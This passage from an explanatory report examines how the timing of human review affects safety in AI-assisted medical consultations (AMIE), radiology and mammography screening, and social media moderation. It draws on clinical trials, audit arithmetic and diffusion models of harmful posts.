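The third criterion is broad enough to cover almost any dangerous mistake. After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same call and corrected any errors. So patients had a second safeguard within minutes and a third within days, when they saw another doctor who had been sent the transcript. But in 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or its summary before the visit.

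No supervisor stopped a chat, but on three occasions the supervisor made a remark to the patient, either during the chat or at the end of it. On one occasion the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. On another, the supervisor explained when to seek emergency care, and on the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that the date of a past operation was in the future. Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) announced in October that the study had been peer-reviewed and published in The Lancet. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), reporting on the published version, gives a higher count of as many as six chats that supervisors corrected or added to.

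This supervision took a lot of doctors' time. A doctor had to be present for the whole chat and the conversation afterwards, whereas g-AMIE's reviewers could read a finished case in less time than a consultation takes. The patient then saw a second doctor anyway. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly or had long medical histories. The supervisors also had to help some patients with passwords, microphones and screen sharing. About 7% of those enrolled could not complete the study because of device problems, and the researchers had already excluded anyone who had only a phone.

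Since the supervisors mostly observed, one of them could perhaps watch several chats at once. That would cut the cost of supervision, but a doctor switching between five patients could lose track of each, as the drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's work did.

Vedadi and colleagues describe an arrangement at the French telehealth company Alan that takes less of a doctor's time. A general practitioner must rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. This is closer to near-real-time review, so the doctor doesn't have to watch the patient type. But 15 minutes is long enough for the patient to act on a bad answer. Alan limits this risk in advance by keeping high-risk conversations away from Mo.

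### What zero stops can show

With no stops in 100 chats, the formula used for Utah's clean reviews gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the rate of stops. However, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality. If the two models are counted separately, at 50 chats each, the bound for each is nearly 6%.

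Supervisors' stops may not match AMIE's errors. Supervisors knew that they would speak to the patient at the end, so they had less reason to interrupt over a moderate error. They may also have overlooked some errors, and their catch rate is unknown because nobody planted errors to test them. Somewhat reassuringly, other doctors later graded the transcripts, three to a case, and on the median rating none of the chats scored badly for the accuracy of AMIE's medical information.

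The patients were at lower risk than average. Clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded people who were known to be pregnant or who had come about their mental health. None of the participants was sent to emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE recognises when someone needs it. Even so, two of the 114 people who began turned out during the chat to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that the booking had not shown. A clinic that used AMIE routinely would see such patients regularly. The participants also knew that a doctor was watching, and probably behaved better than people do with a chatbot at home.

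AMIE wrote a full management plan for each patient, which the researchers stored without showing it to the patient or the doctor. Raters who did not know the source scored two of AMIE's 98 plans unfavourably for safety, and none of the doctors' plans. The overall difference in safety was not statistically significant. Still, supervisors might have had more to stop if AMIE had delivered its plans directly, so the safety record depends partly on the plans being withheld.

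The evidence suggests that AMIE can interview screened patients under close supervision and that serious trouble is not common. It doesn't show that the supervisor is unnecessary, because in three to six of the chats a doctor found something worth adding or correcting. One of those remarks was a check for an emergency.

### Why the two studies can't settle the question of timing

The studies can't be used to compare delayed review with live supervision, because they differed in almost every other way. AMIE's top diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the simulated cases and 56% of the real ones, but the live supervisors had no part in making those diagnoses.

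| | Simulation | Clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Actors in 60 written scenarios | 100 real patients, screened beforehand |
| AI model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 2.5 Flash |
| What the patient heard from AMIE | Questions and a summary | Possible diagnoses and, on request, next steps |
| The doctor's task | Edit and release a written assessment | Watch for danger and stop the chat |
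| Main measure of supervision | Ratings of notes, edits and decisions | Number and type of stops |
| Further safeguards | A follow-up, if the reviewer asked for one | Immediate debrief, then an appointment |

In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) present live and asynchronous oversight as separate approaches and note that the clinic study had no controlled comparison.

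A fair trial would use one version of AMIE to write an assessment for every patient, and would randomly assign when a doctor reviewed it. In one group, a doctor would approve the assessment before the patient saw it. In another, the patient would see it immediately while a doctor watched. In a third, a doctor would read it the next day. The doctors in every group should have the same experience, training, information and power to correct the advice. The patients should also have the same follow-up appointments, because an appointment the next morning can hide the harm of a slow review. Researchers would need to measure the errors doctors caught, the good advice they made worse, the time they spent, and any harm from waiting.

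Such a trial would have to be large if it relied on errors that arose naturally. Suppose live supervisors catch 90% of errors and later reviewers catch 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 100 errors in each group. If errors occurred in three chats out of 100, as supervisors' remarks did in the clinic preprint, researchers would need more than 3,000 chats per group. With actors, they could plant the errors and use far fewer chats, but they would learn little about actual harm.

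No AMIE study published in 2026 appears to have made this comparison. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in *Nature*, compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 simulated cases, each with several visits. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) extended the simulated comparison with doctors to audio and video. Both concern how well AMIE performs as a clinician. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger trial with real patients and Included Health, an American healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* still listed it as ongoing in August. The trial will compare AI-supported virtual care with standard practice, which should give much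 better evidence on safety than 100 closely watched chats. But unless it also varies when doctors review AMIE's advice, it won't show how much the timing matters.

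## Medical images: preliminary reports corrected later and AI-supported screening

Radiology departments relied on late review long before they had AI. In many hospitals, a trainee or a radiologist working remotely reads urgent scans at night, and emergency doctors treat patients based on that provisional report. A senior radiologist checks it the next morning. The first reader is human, but the timing matches near-real-time review of an AI system.

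### Overnight scans checked in the morning

Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, compared trainees' and senior radiologists' readings of 993 CT and MRI scans from 21 nights in 2022 at a large hospital in Nottingham, England. The senior radiologists disagreed with the trainees on 144 scans (14.5%). Most of the differences would not have changed urgent treatment, but 56 (5.6% of all scans, or two to three a night) could have. Eighteen of the 56 were major, meaning the trainee had got a critical finding wrong and the patient's long-term health might suffer. Earlier studies found overall disagreement rates of 2% to 15%, and as high as 30% outside normal hours.

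In 45 of the 56 cases, the trainee's report did not mention the finding, so the emergency doctor reading it had no hint that anything was wrong. The hospital could not easily have guessed which reports to check first, because neither the trainee's seniority nor the hour of the night made a statistically significant difference. The part of the body did, but it would have been a misleading guide. Brain and head scans had a lower rate of disagreement (11.7%) than scans of the chest and abdomen (21.6%), but there were so many of them that they accounted for 8 of the 18 major errors.

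Two years later, the researchers looked up the patients whose two reports had differed and found no documented harm. This is encouraging, but there were only 18 major errors. Even if 15% of such errors did lasting harm, a hospital would still have a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 18, by the formula used for Utah's clean reviews. The follow-up also left out every patient whose problem both readers missed. The senior radiologists were checking the trainee's report rather than reading the scan afresh, and seeing someone else's answer first can affect a reviewer's judgement.

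In this setting, waiting for approval is itself dangerous. If the hospital had held every report until morning, all 993 patients, some of them with emergencies, would have waited so that the care of 56 might improve. The realistic alternative to late review is a senior radiologist on duty all night, which costs money but doesn't delay any patient's report.

### How long a missed finding can wait

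*Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees in an urban teaching hospital emergency department* describes what can happen when a trainee misreads a scan. A patient comes in with a headache, the trainee reads the CT scan as normal, and the emergency doctor sends the patient home. Up to 36 hours later, the final reading reveals bleeding inside the skull. Another patient is sent home with a diagnosis of gastroenteritis, but the final reading shows appendicitis. In both cases, staff have to contact the patient and bring them back, often urgently. If the patient had still been in the hospital, staff could have acted on the correction within minutes.

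The time available to correct a report varies greatly between conditions. Doctors usually give clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. If the morning check in Nottingham began at 9 am, a report from the busiest hour, between 11 pm and midnight, waited at least nine hours. That is too late for the drugs, although surgeons can remove some clots up to a day after the stroke. A patient with heavy internal bleeding may die before morning unless falling blood pressure alerts the staff first. Appendicitis allows more time, though the risk of rupture grows. For a small lung nodule, doctors often only repeat the scan some months later, so waiting until the next day, or even the next week, for a correction makes almost no difference. The main danger with a nodule is that the correction goes to a doctor who never passes it on.

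A hospital could use these differences by calling a senior radiologist at once for suspected strokes and bleeding, and leaving other cases until morning. This would help only when the symptoms had already raised the suspicion, as they usually do for strokes.

Cancer screening allows much more time for review. Most breast cancers grow over months or years, so a week's delay makes little difference to the outcome, whether the second reading happens before or after the woman gets her result. There is little to gain from leaving the review until after she gets it, because a woman who feels well, unlike the patient in the emergency department, can wait a few more days for her letter. The main saving in screening comes from having fewer people read each image, and a large Swedish trial tested one way of doing that.

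### The MASAI trial

Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one in which an AI system determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each level.

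| Risk score | Radiologists who read it | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The same, with the riskiest 1% of all examinations flagged |

Readers could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after their own reading. They then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. For the flagged 1%, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI could therefore strongly influence decisions, but radiologists made all of them. MASAI tested a lighter form of review before effect, since at least one radiologist still had to read each woman's images before she got a result.

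Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They still found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), with 83 more recalls, so there were almost no extra false alarms.

Screening that finds more cancers could still miss dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be between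 a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would raise the rate by no more than 20%, so the result only just met their standard.

Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. This difference was significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The percentages work out as follows:

- with AI, 338 / (338 + 82 interval cancers) = 80.5%
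- without AI, 262 / (262 + 93 interval cancers) = 73.8%

The totals are 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, although two random groups of this size should have had about the same number. Some of the missing cancers in the standard group were probably still growing unnoticed when the two years ended. A cancer that the radiologists miss doesn't count as a miss if it causes no symptoms in that time, which makes both percentages look better than they should, probably the standard group's more. The AI group's extra cancers may also include some that would never have caused trouble, but Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which makes this less of a concern.

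### Waiting years for the answer

Interval cancers allow a retrospective review of screening because they can reveal earlier mistakes, but they are an imprecise measure of how well anyone read the images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss screening programme and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. In the other 69%, nothing was visible even in hindsight, so no reader could fairly have been expected to catch the cancer. If the same share applied to the Swedish MASAI trial, its interval cancers would include about 25 avoidable misses with AI and 29 without, out of more than 100,000 women. With numbers that small, a real difference in reading quality could easily go undetected.

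The answer also took nearly five years. The first women joined in April 2021, the last in December 2022, and the paper on interval cancers came out in January 2026. Researchers did have earlier signals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 participants, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. If the AI had been leading radiologists to overlook many cancers, the detection rate with AI should have fallen well before any interval cancers appeared.

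The software may have changed by the time a slow check produces results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the old one, so more of these cancers would go to two readers under MASAI's rules. The update could as easily have made results worse, and the trial's interval cancers would not have shown this because the trial used the old version.

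### Images that no radiologist reads

Some companies now want AI to report normal images without a radiologist. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certification for software that does this in breast screening. The AI reports mammograms that it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers organised screening and excludes women who already have symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the new mode straight away.

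The evidence for leaving examinations unread when AI labels them normal is mostly indirect. Vara's main study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), compared double reading with and without AI support in more than 460,000 women in Germany. The company funded the study, according to MedTech Dive. The AI labelled 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. The researchers also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read those examinations, but this calculation could count only cancers that had been found.

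Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women that tested a method in which the AI alone cleared low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers ran this alongside ordinary double reading. The AI method cut the radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer, a much worse ratio than in MASAI. The design was good for a first test because ordinary readers could still catch what the AI cleared by mistake, but this also means the study does not show what happens without them.

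A low error rate among cleared images can also be misleading. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation in screening mammography*. Software that cleared images at random would therefore be right more than 99% of the time. It is more useful to compare the number of cancers among the images the AI cleared with the number expected if it had picked those images at random.

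The Lithuanian company Oxipit already has a European certificate for ChestLink, its chest X-ray product. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a study in which clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of the 9,821 X-rays that ChestLink classed as normal. The disagreement was clinically significant in 15 cases, or 0.15% of the 9,821. In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit recommends starting with a hospital's past images, then having staff monitor the AI's preliminary reports, and only then letting it report alone. Utah's plan for prescriptions follows much the same order.

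In Britain the last step would be illegal, because a human must sign off every report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom*, explain why hospitals might want the rule changed. An estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. For a patient with an undiagnosed lung cancer, a month's wait may do more harm than a slightly less accurate reading the same day. Hospitals could avoid much of this harm and still keep human review if the AI moved suspicious images to the front of the queue and radiologists read the probably normal ones later. This would shorten the dangerous waits but would not reduce the total work, which also matters given a 30% shortage of radiologists.

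Nash and colleagues also point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. An AI given only the X-ray cannot identify this need, however well it reads the image. Their proposed workflow lets the treating doctor ask for a radiologist's review.

People choose the threshold that determines how cautious the AI is. Nash and colleagues report that with thresholds that catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, systems recognise only 28% to 67% of the normal ones, so much of the hoped-for saving in work disappears. A looser threshold saves more work but misses more abnormal X-rays. In an example published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the AI missed a possibly misplaced catheter when its threshold was set to catch 98% of abnormal images, but flagged it at 99%.

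### How long a sampled audit takes to notice a fault

When radiologists stop reading the normal images, the hospital can no longer find errors in its usual way, by comparing one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of these images. They doubt that complaints and incident reports would be enough, since staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

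Such an audit can be slow. Suppose an AI reports 2,000 chest X-rays a month as normal and makes a serious miss in 0.15% of them, the rate in the ChestLink comparison, which comes to 3 a month. Then a fault, perhaps after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, triples the number to 9 a month. Radiologists re-read 5% of the images, or 100 a month, and we assume for now that they catch every error among them.

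The average wait for the first error in the sample is

1 / (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.0045), or about 2.2 months.

One error is weak evidence of a fault, because the audit would find one every six or seven months even without a fault. The hospital needs a rule to distinguish chance from a real change. Suppose it investigates if the auditors find at least five errors in 1,200 re-readings. This would happen about 4% of the time without a fault and about 63% of the time with the fault. The larger the share of images that radiologists re-read, the sooner they complete the 1,200 re-readings.

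| Share re-read | Time to reach 1,200 readings | Extra serious misses by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 months | 72 |
| 20% | 3 months | 18 |
| 100% | 18 days | About 4 |

After a year of 5% sampling, the hospital still has more than a one-in-three chance of not having noticed the fault. If the auditors catch only half of the errors, they need twice as many readings for the same result. If serious misses are ten times rarer both before and after the fault, the auditors need ten times as many readings, and the 5% audit takes ten years. There would still be 72 extra misses by then, because the errors would also accumulate ten times more slowly.

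Auditing a 5% sample is a much weaker safeguard than the morning check on overnight scans. In Nottingham, a second reader checked nearly every wrong trainee report within hours. With a 5% sample, 95% of patients with a serious miss get no second reading, and the audit helps them only if it leads to a wider search. The good record of overnight reporting is therefore a reason to trust prompt, complete second reading, but it is very little evidence about sampling.

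Vara relies on faster signals. Its monitoring system, ATMON, tracks changes in mammography machines, daily performance data, and each site's rates of recall and cancer detection, and returns a site to full human reading when these measures go outside set limits. A change of machine is visible immediately, but a fall in cancer detection takes longer to confirm. If the rate dropped from 6 to 5 per 1,000 women, a simple statistical test (at the 5% level, looking only for a fall) would need about 35,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take almost three years at a site that screens 1,000 women a month. Vara's software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, so a bad update that affected every site could show up in the results of less than a week's screening, once the biopsies were done. A fault at one small clinic might go unnoticed until the interval cancers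 appeared.

Hospitals can improve on a purely random sample by re-reading more of the images that scored just below the threshold, and more from any new machine, while keeping a random portion to estimate the overall error rate. They could also mix the audit images into radiologists' ordinary work without labelling them. Nash and colleagues recommend giving radiologists some normal images anyway, because people who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like. After every software update, a hospital could also run the AI on a stored set of images with confirmed cancers, which would expose a badly broken version in an afternoon, before it cleared any patients.

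## Harmful posts: how much harm each hour of delay allows

Social media companies publish most posts before anyone checks them. A ranking algorithm determines whose feeds they appear in, and moderators remove harmful ones after software or a user flags them. In the meantime, more people see these posts and some share them. Two models estimate how much of this harm a late removal can still prevent, and they seem to disagree. According to one, removal after 24 hours is still worthwhile, but the other suggests that removal achieves very little at the speeds platforms manage.

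### Posts that lead to other posts

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, model a harmful post much like a case of an infectious disease. The post directly prompts some harmful replies and reposts, its "offspring", and each of those may prompt more. The model uses three quantities:

- *Potential harm*, n∗, is the average number of harmful posts that one post directly causes if nobody removes it.
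- *Half-life* is the time a post takes to produce half of its direct offspring.
- *Harm reduction* is the share of the whole family of harmful posts that removal prevents.

As long as n∗ is below one, the chain eventually dies out. Counting the first post, the average family then has 1 + n∗ + n∗² + …, or 1 / (1 − n∗), members. If moderators remove every post in the family after a delay Δ, each has time for only nΔ direct offspring, and the family shrinks to 1 / (1 − nΔ). This gives

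harm reduction = (n∗ − nΔ) / (1 − nΔ).

To find nΔ, one has to know how quickly people lose interest in a post. Schneider and Rizoiu use a curve that falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly:

nΔ = n∗ × [1 − (c / (c + Δ))^θ]

The shift parameter *c*, which they set to 30 seconds, is the wait before anyone reacts. The exponent θ determines how fast interest fades and can be calculated from the half-life, which equals c × (2^(1/θ) − 1).

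They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. For #climatescam, a hashtag associated with climate change denial, the median n∗ was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.48 minutes. These values give a θ of about 0.25 and an average family of four posts if nobody intervenes. The table gives the harm reduction for different delays, and its last two columns show the results if one assumption changes.

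| Removal after | Posts in the family | Harm reduction | If moderators remove only the first post | If interest halves every 7.48 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1.0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 | 58% | 35% | 54% |
| 1 hour | 2.1 | 47% | 23% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 2.8 | 29% | 10% | 0% |

In the original model, the first hour of delay lowers harm reduction by about 28 percentage points. The next 23 hours together lower it by about 18 more, or 0.8 per hour. A moderator choosing between a fresh post and a day-old post that are otherwise alike should therefore take the fresh one first. Even instant removal reduces harm by only 75%, because the formula includes the first post as harm already done. If that post is excluded, removal after a day prevents 39% of the others.

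Late removal prevents a larger share of harm when posts spread more readily. Schneider and Rizoiu also studied #americafirst, where posts spread less readily than in #climatescam, with a median n∗ of 0.44 and a median half-life of 13.97 minutes. Removing an #americafirst post after 24 hours prevents only 13% of its harm, a smaller share than for #climatescam, even though more of its direct offspring are still to come (19% compared with 14%).

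Later generations explain this. Removing every #climatescam post after a day cuts the first generation of offspring by 14%, the second by 25% and the third by 36%, because each generation has fewer parents and each parent has less time to produce offspring. #americafirst families average fewer than two members, so there are few later generations to prevent. If #climatescam posts had an n∗ of 0.9 and the same half-life, removal after a day would prevent 55% of the harm.

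Rizoiu and Schneider therefore advise people who flag posts to concentrate on those with the highest potential harm, which they estimate from how earlier discussions spread. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't make delay safe for such posts. With an n∗ of 0.9, the family would reach about 4.5 posts despite removal after a day, more than an average #climatescam family reaches without removal.

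The 29% figure also depends on the slow tail of the fitted curve, where one direct offspring in twenty arrives more than 55 days after the original post. That seems long for a tweet. If interest instead kept halving every 7.48 minutes, almost nothing would be left to prevent after an hour. The figure also assumes that moderators find and remove every harmful post in the family. If they remove only the first, the benefit after a day drops from 29% to 10%.

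### A simulated social network

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a simulation with 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links, derived from Twitter data. At each step, an account can write a new message, reshare one from its feed or do nothing. Accounts are more likely to reshare messages that are appealing, recent and popular.

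The simulator extends a model that Lou, Flammini and Menczer designed to study bots (*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, 2019). In that model, each feed holds a limited number of messages, which represents people's limited attention, and new messages push out old ones. An illegal message that nobody reshares therefore disappears from view even if no moderator finds it.

In the main simulations, about one message in a hundred is illegal. Every illegal message has the same chance of being removed at each step, however old it is. The share still online after time *t* is therefore e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay. Removal deletes the message from all feeds at once. Truong and colleagues compare the results with those of a network where nothing is removed.

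Removing illegal messages after an average delay of less than about nine hours cut the amount of illegal content in feeds by 95% to 100%. With an average delay of one day, the number of people who saw any illegal content and the number of times they saw it fell by only about 60%. Removal had almost no effect when the average delay was more than 46 days. These delays are averages, so some messages stay up longer. When the average is one day, 37% of illegal messages stay up for more than a day and 5% for more than three.

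The results for delays of a few hours should be treated with caution because the simulation appears to advance one day at a time. It uses daily activity levels and counts τ in both days and steps. If so, an average delay of nine hours means that 93% of illegal messages disappear at each step, and an average of one day means that 63% do, which is close to the reductions that Truong and colleagues report. The length of the step may therefore explain much of the result, and the model may be of little use for understanding how a post spreads in its first few hours.

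A later version of the simulator has a similar problem. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and reproduced many features of the data well. But the median time from a post to its first reshare was 4.9 hours in the simulation and about six minutes in reality.

### How long platforms take

Truong and colleagues took their delay figures from a European Union database in which platforms explain individual moderation decisions. They selected the 2024 records in which Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat had called the content illegal, and measured the time from posting to removal. This time is the oversight latency plus the time needed to carry out the decision. It ranged from several days to weeks, and in some cases up to a year.

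The delay varied greatly with the type of content. On TikTok, the fitted average was between 1 and 54 days, depending on the type. On YouTube it was between 12 days and 2,362 days, or about six and a half years. One can convert these averages into removal half-lives, the time by which half of the illegal posts are gone:

| Platform | Removal half-life, fastest type of content | Removal half-life, slowest type |
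|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 17 hours | 37 days |
| YouTube | 8 days | 4.5 years |

The fitted curves describe most of the records better than they describe the longest delays. Some posts stay online far longer than a constant chance of removal would predict, and these can greatly raise the average delay. Suppose a platform removes nine harmful posts in ten after one hour and the tenth after ten days. Its average delay is about 25 hours. In a simulation with the same average and a constant chance of removal, only 4% of posts would be gone after an hour. If most people see a post on its first day, the platform prevents much more harm than the simulation would suggest. An average can therefore hide many prompt reviews, just as the cost model showed that a median can hide a few very late ones.

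The study also covers only a small and possibly unusual part of platforms' moderation, because platforms class more than 99% of the content they moderate as a breach of their own rules rather than as illegal. The records probably underrepresent spam that software deletes within seconds. But they also omit posts that nobody ever removed, which makes the delays look shorter than they are.

### Why the two models differ

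For a delay of about a day, Truong and colleagues' figure is 60%, about twice Schneider and Rizoiu's 29%. Truong and colleagues are still more pessimistic overall because of the delays they found in the records. Schneider and Rizoiu asked what would happen if platforms removed posts within 24 hours, which they took to be the legal limit. Both studies imply that faster removal would help, and much of their apparent disagreement is about whether platforms act within a day.

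The 60% and 29% figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about how long posts keep spreading. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, a #climatescam post has already produced half of its direct offspring after seven and a half minutes, so removal the next day comes very late. In the simulation, messages can circulate for days, so there is more left to prevent.

Removal also has more effect in the simulation, because it deletes a message and all its reshares together. Schneider and Rizoiu time each harmful offspring separately, so a reply posted 23 hours after the first post stays up for another 24 hours.

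Finally, the models measure different harms. Schneider and Rizoiu count harmful posts, regardless of how many people see each one. Truong and colleagues count views, people reached and the share of feeds taken up by illegal content. In their model, a message that disappears before anyone sees it does no harm, so the reduction in harm can approach 100%, well above the 75% ceiling for #climatescam.

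The harm a delay allows depends at least as much on the platform as on the model. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates of the half-life of posts in general: 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. One day is 60 half-lives on Twitter but about a ninth of one on YouTube. Review the next morning may therefore be adequate for an ordinary YouTube video, but a tweet will usually have reached most of its audience by then.

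### Measurements on Facebook

Studies of real posts are less encouraging than the simulation. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) followed Facebook posts around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Posts received 90% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) within 30 hours. The median removal came after 21 hours, and removals prevented only about 21% of the removed posts' predicted engagement. During the crisis, these figures did not change meaningfully until six days had passed and Facebook had twice announced changes.

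Edelson, Kovba and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (2025) and found that removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement. They tracked more than 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian over about six weeks in 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). The median post took three hours to reach half of its engagement, and posts received 83.5% of their engagement within 48 hours. In the cost model, the recoverable share is therefore about half after three hours and about a sixth after two days.

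This supports the idea that interest fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If engagement halved every three hours, almost none would be left after two days. But a mixture of short-lived and long-lived posts could produce the same pattern.

The 24% to 30% and Schneider and Rizoiu's 29% measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. Edelson and colleagues counted engagement with the removed post itself and left out the later posts it might have inspired. The closest equivalent in Schneider and Rizoiu's model is the 14% to 19% of direct offspring still to come after a day. Facebook posts also age more slowly than tweets, so late removal should prevent more there.

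The study probably underestimates what moderation as a whole achieves. The researchers checked the English pages every six hours and the others every two, so their data may be missing posts that Facebook removed within minutes, as well as any it blocked at upload. Most of the removed posts were some form of spam, which may spread differently from threats or hate speech.

The top 1% of the English posts received 58% of the engagement. If moderators could identify those posts early, they would prevent far more harm than by shortening every delay equally. Edelson argues that the problem is a fast feed combined with slow moderation. A platform could therefore also slow the feed by not recommending a suspicious post widely until someone has reviewed it. Truong and colleagues make a similar suggestion for content whose legality takes time to assess. Harmless posts would lose some of their audience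 while they wait, but this does less damage than holding back every post.

A user who is kept from seeing one harmful post may see another instead. Verdolotti and colleagues simulated bans on accounts that spread low-quality vaccine content. The bans achieved less than one would expect from deleting those accounts' posts from the record, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts. The Facebook estimates don't account for this effect.

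### Copies of the Christchurch video

Removing a harmful post no longer stops its spread once someone has saved a copy. On March 15, 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. Sonderby (2019) writes in *Update on New Zealand* that the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and that nobody reported it until 29 minutes after the broadcast began. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, after about 4,000 views.

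*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) explains why Facebook did not act sooner. Facebook had too few similar videos to train its detection software, which also had to distinguish real shootings from the many livestreams of video games. Facebook urgently reviewed reports about live videos, but once a broadcast had ended, it did so only for reports of suicide. The person who reported the attack had chosen another category.

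Faster review of that report would not have stopped the video from spreading. A New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald carried in 2022, found that someone had uploaded a recording to the file-hosting site Mega six minutes into the broadcast, 23 minutes before the first report. To prevent the copy, a reviewer would have had to notice the attack and cut the broadcast within those six minutes.

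Over the next 24 hours, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times. Facebook blocked 1.2 million of these uploads and removed about 300,000 copies after they had appeared. If each of those copies had only ten views, together they had 750 times as many views as the original.

The blocking relied on a digital fingerprint of the video, or *hash*, which software compared with each new upload. A late human decision about one video therefore allowed software to check later uploads before they appeared. The check failed when a copy looked too different. Some people edited the video to evade it, while others filmed a screen with their phones or recorded a television broadcast. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began to match the soundtrack as well.

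Neither diffusion model represents this well. In the simulation, removing a message deletes it everywhere, whereas a saved file remains on somebody's computer or another website. Schneider and Rizoiu's model includes a background rate of new posts that no earlier post caused, which would cover uploads from saved files. But their measure of harm reduction counts only the offspring of one post, so it excludes these uploads.

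Even fast intervention can fail to stop a video from spreading. In 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a grocery store in Buffalo, New York, Amazon's livestreaming site cut off his broadcast in less than two minutes. Someone had already recorded it, and links to the recording spread widely.

A broadcast delay, like the one television stations use, would give reviewers more time. Rosen rejected this for Facebook because there were millions of live broadcasts a day, and because a delay would also postpone users' reports and any call to the emergency services. A delay is of little use unless a person or software checks the video before the public sees it. Delaying only the small number of broadcasts that software had flagged as suspicious would be more practical, but the software did not flag this broadcast.

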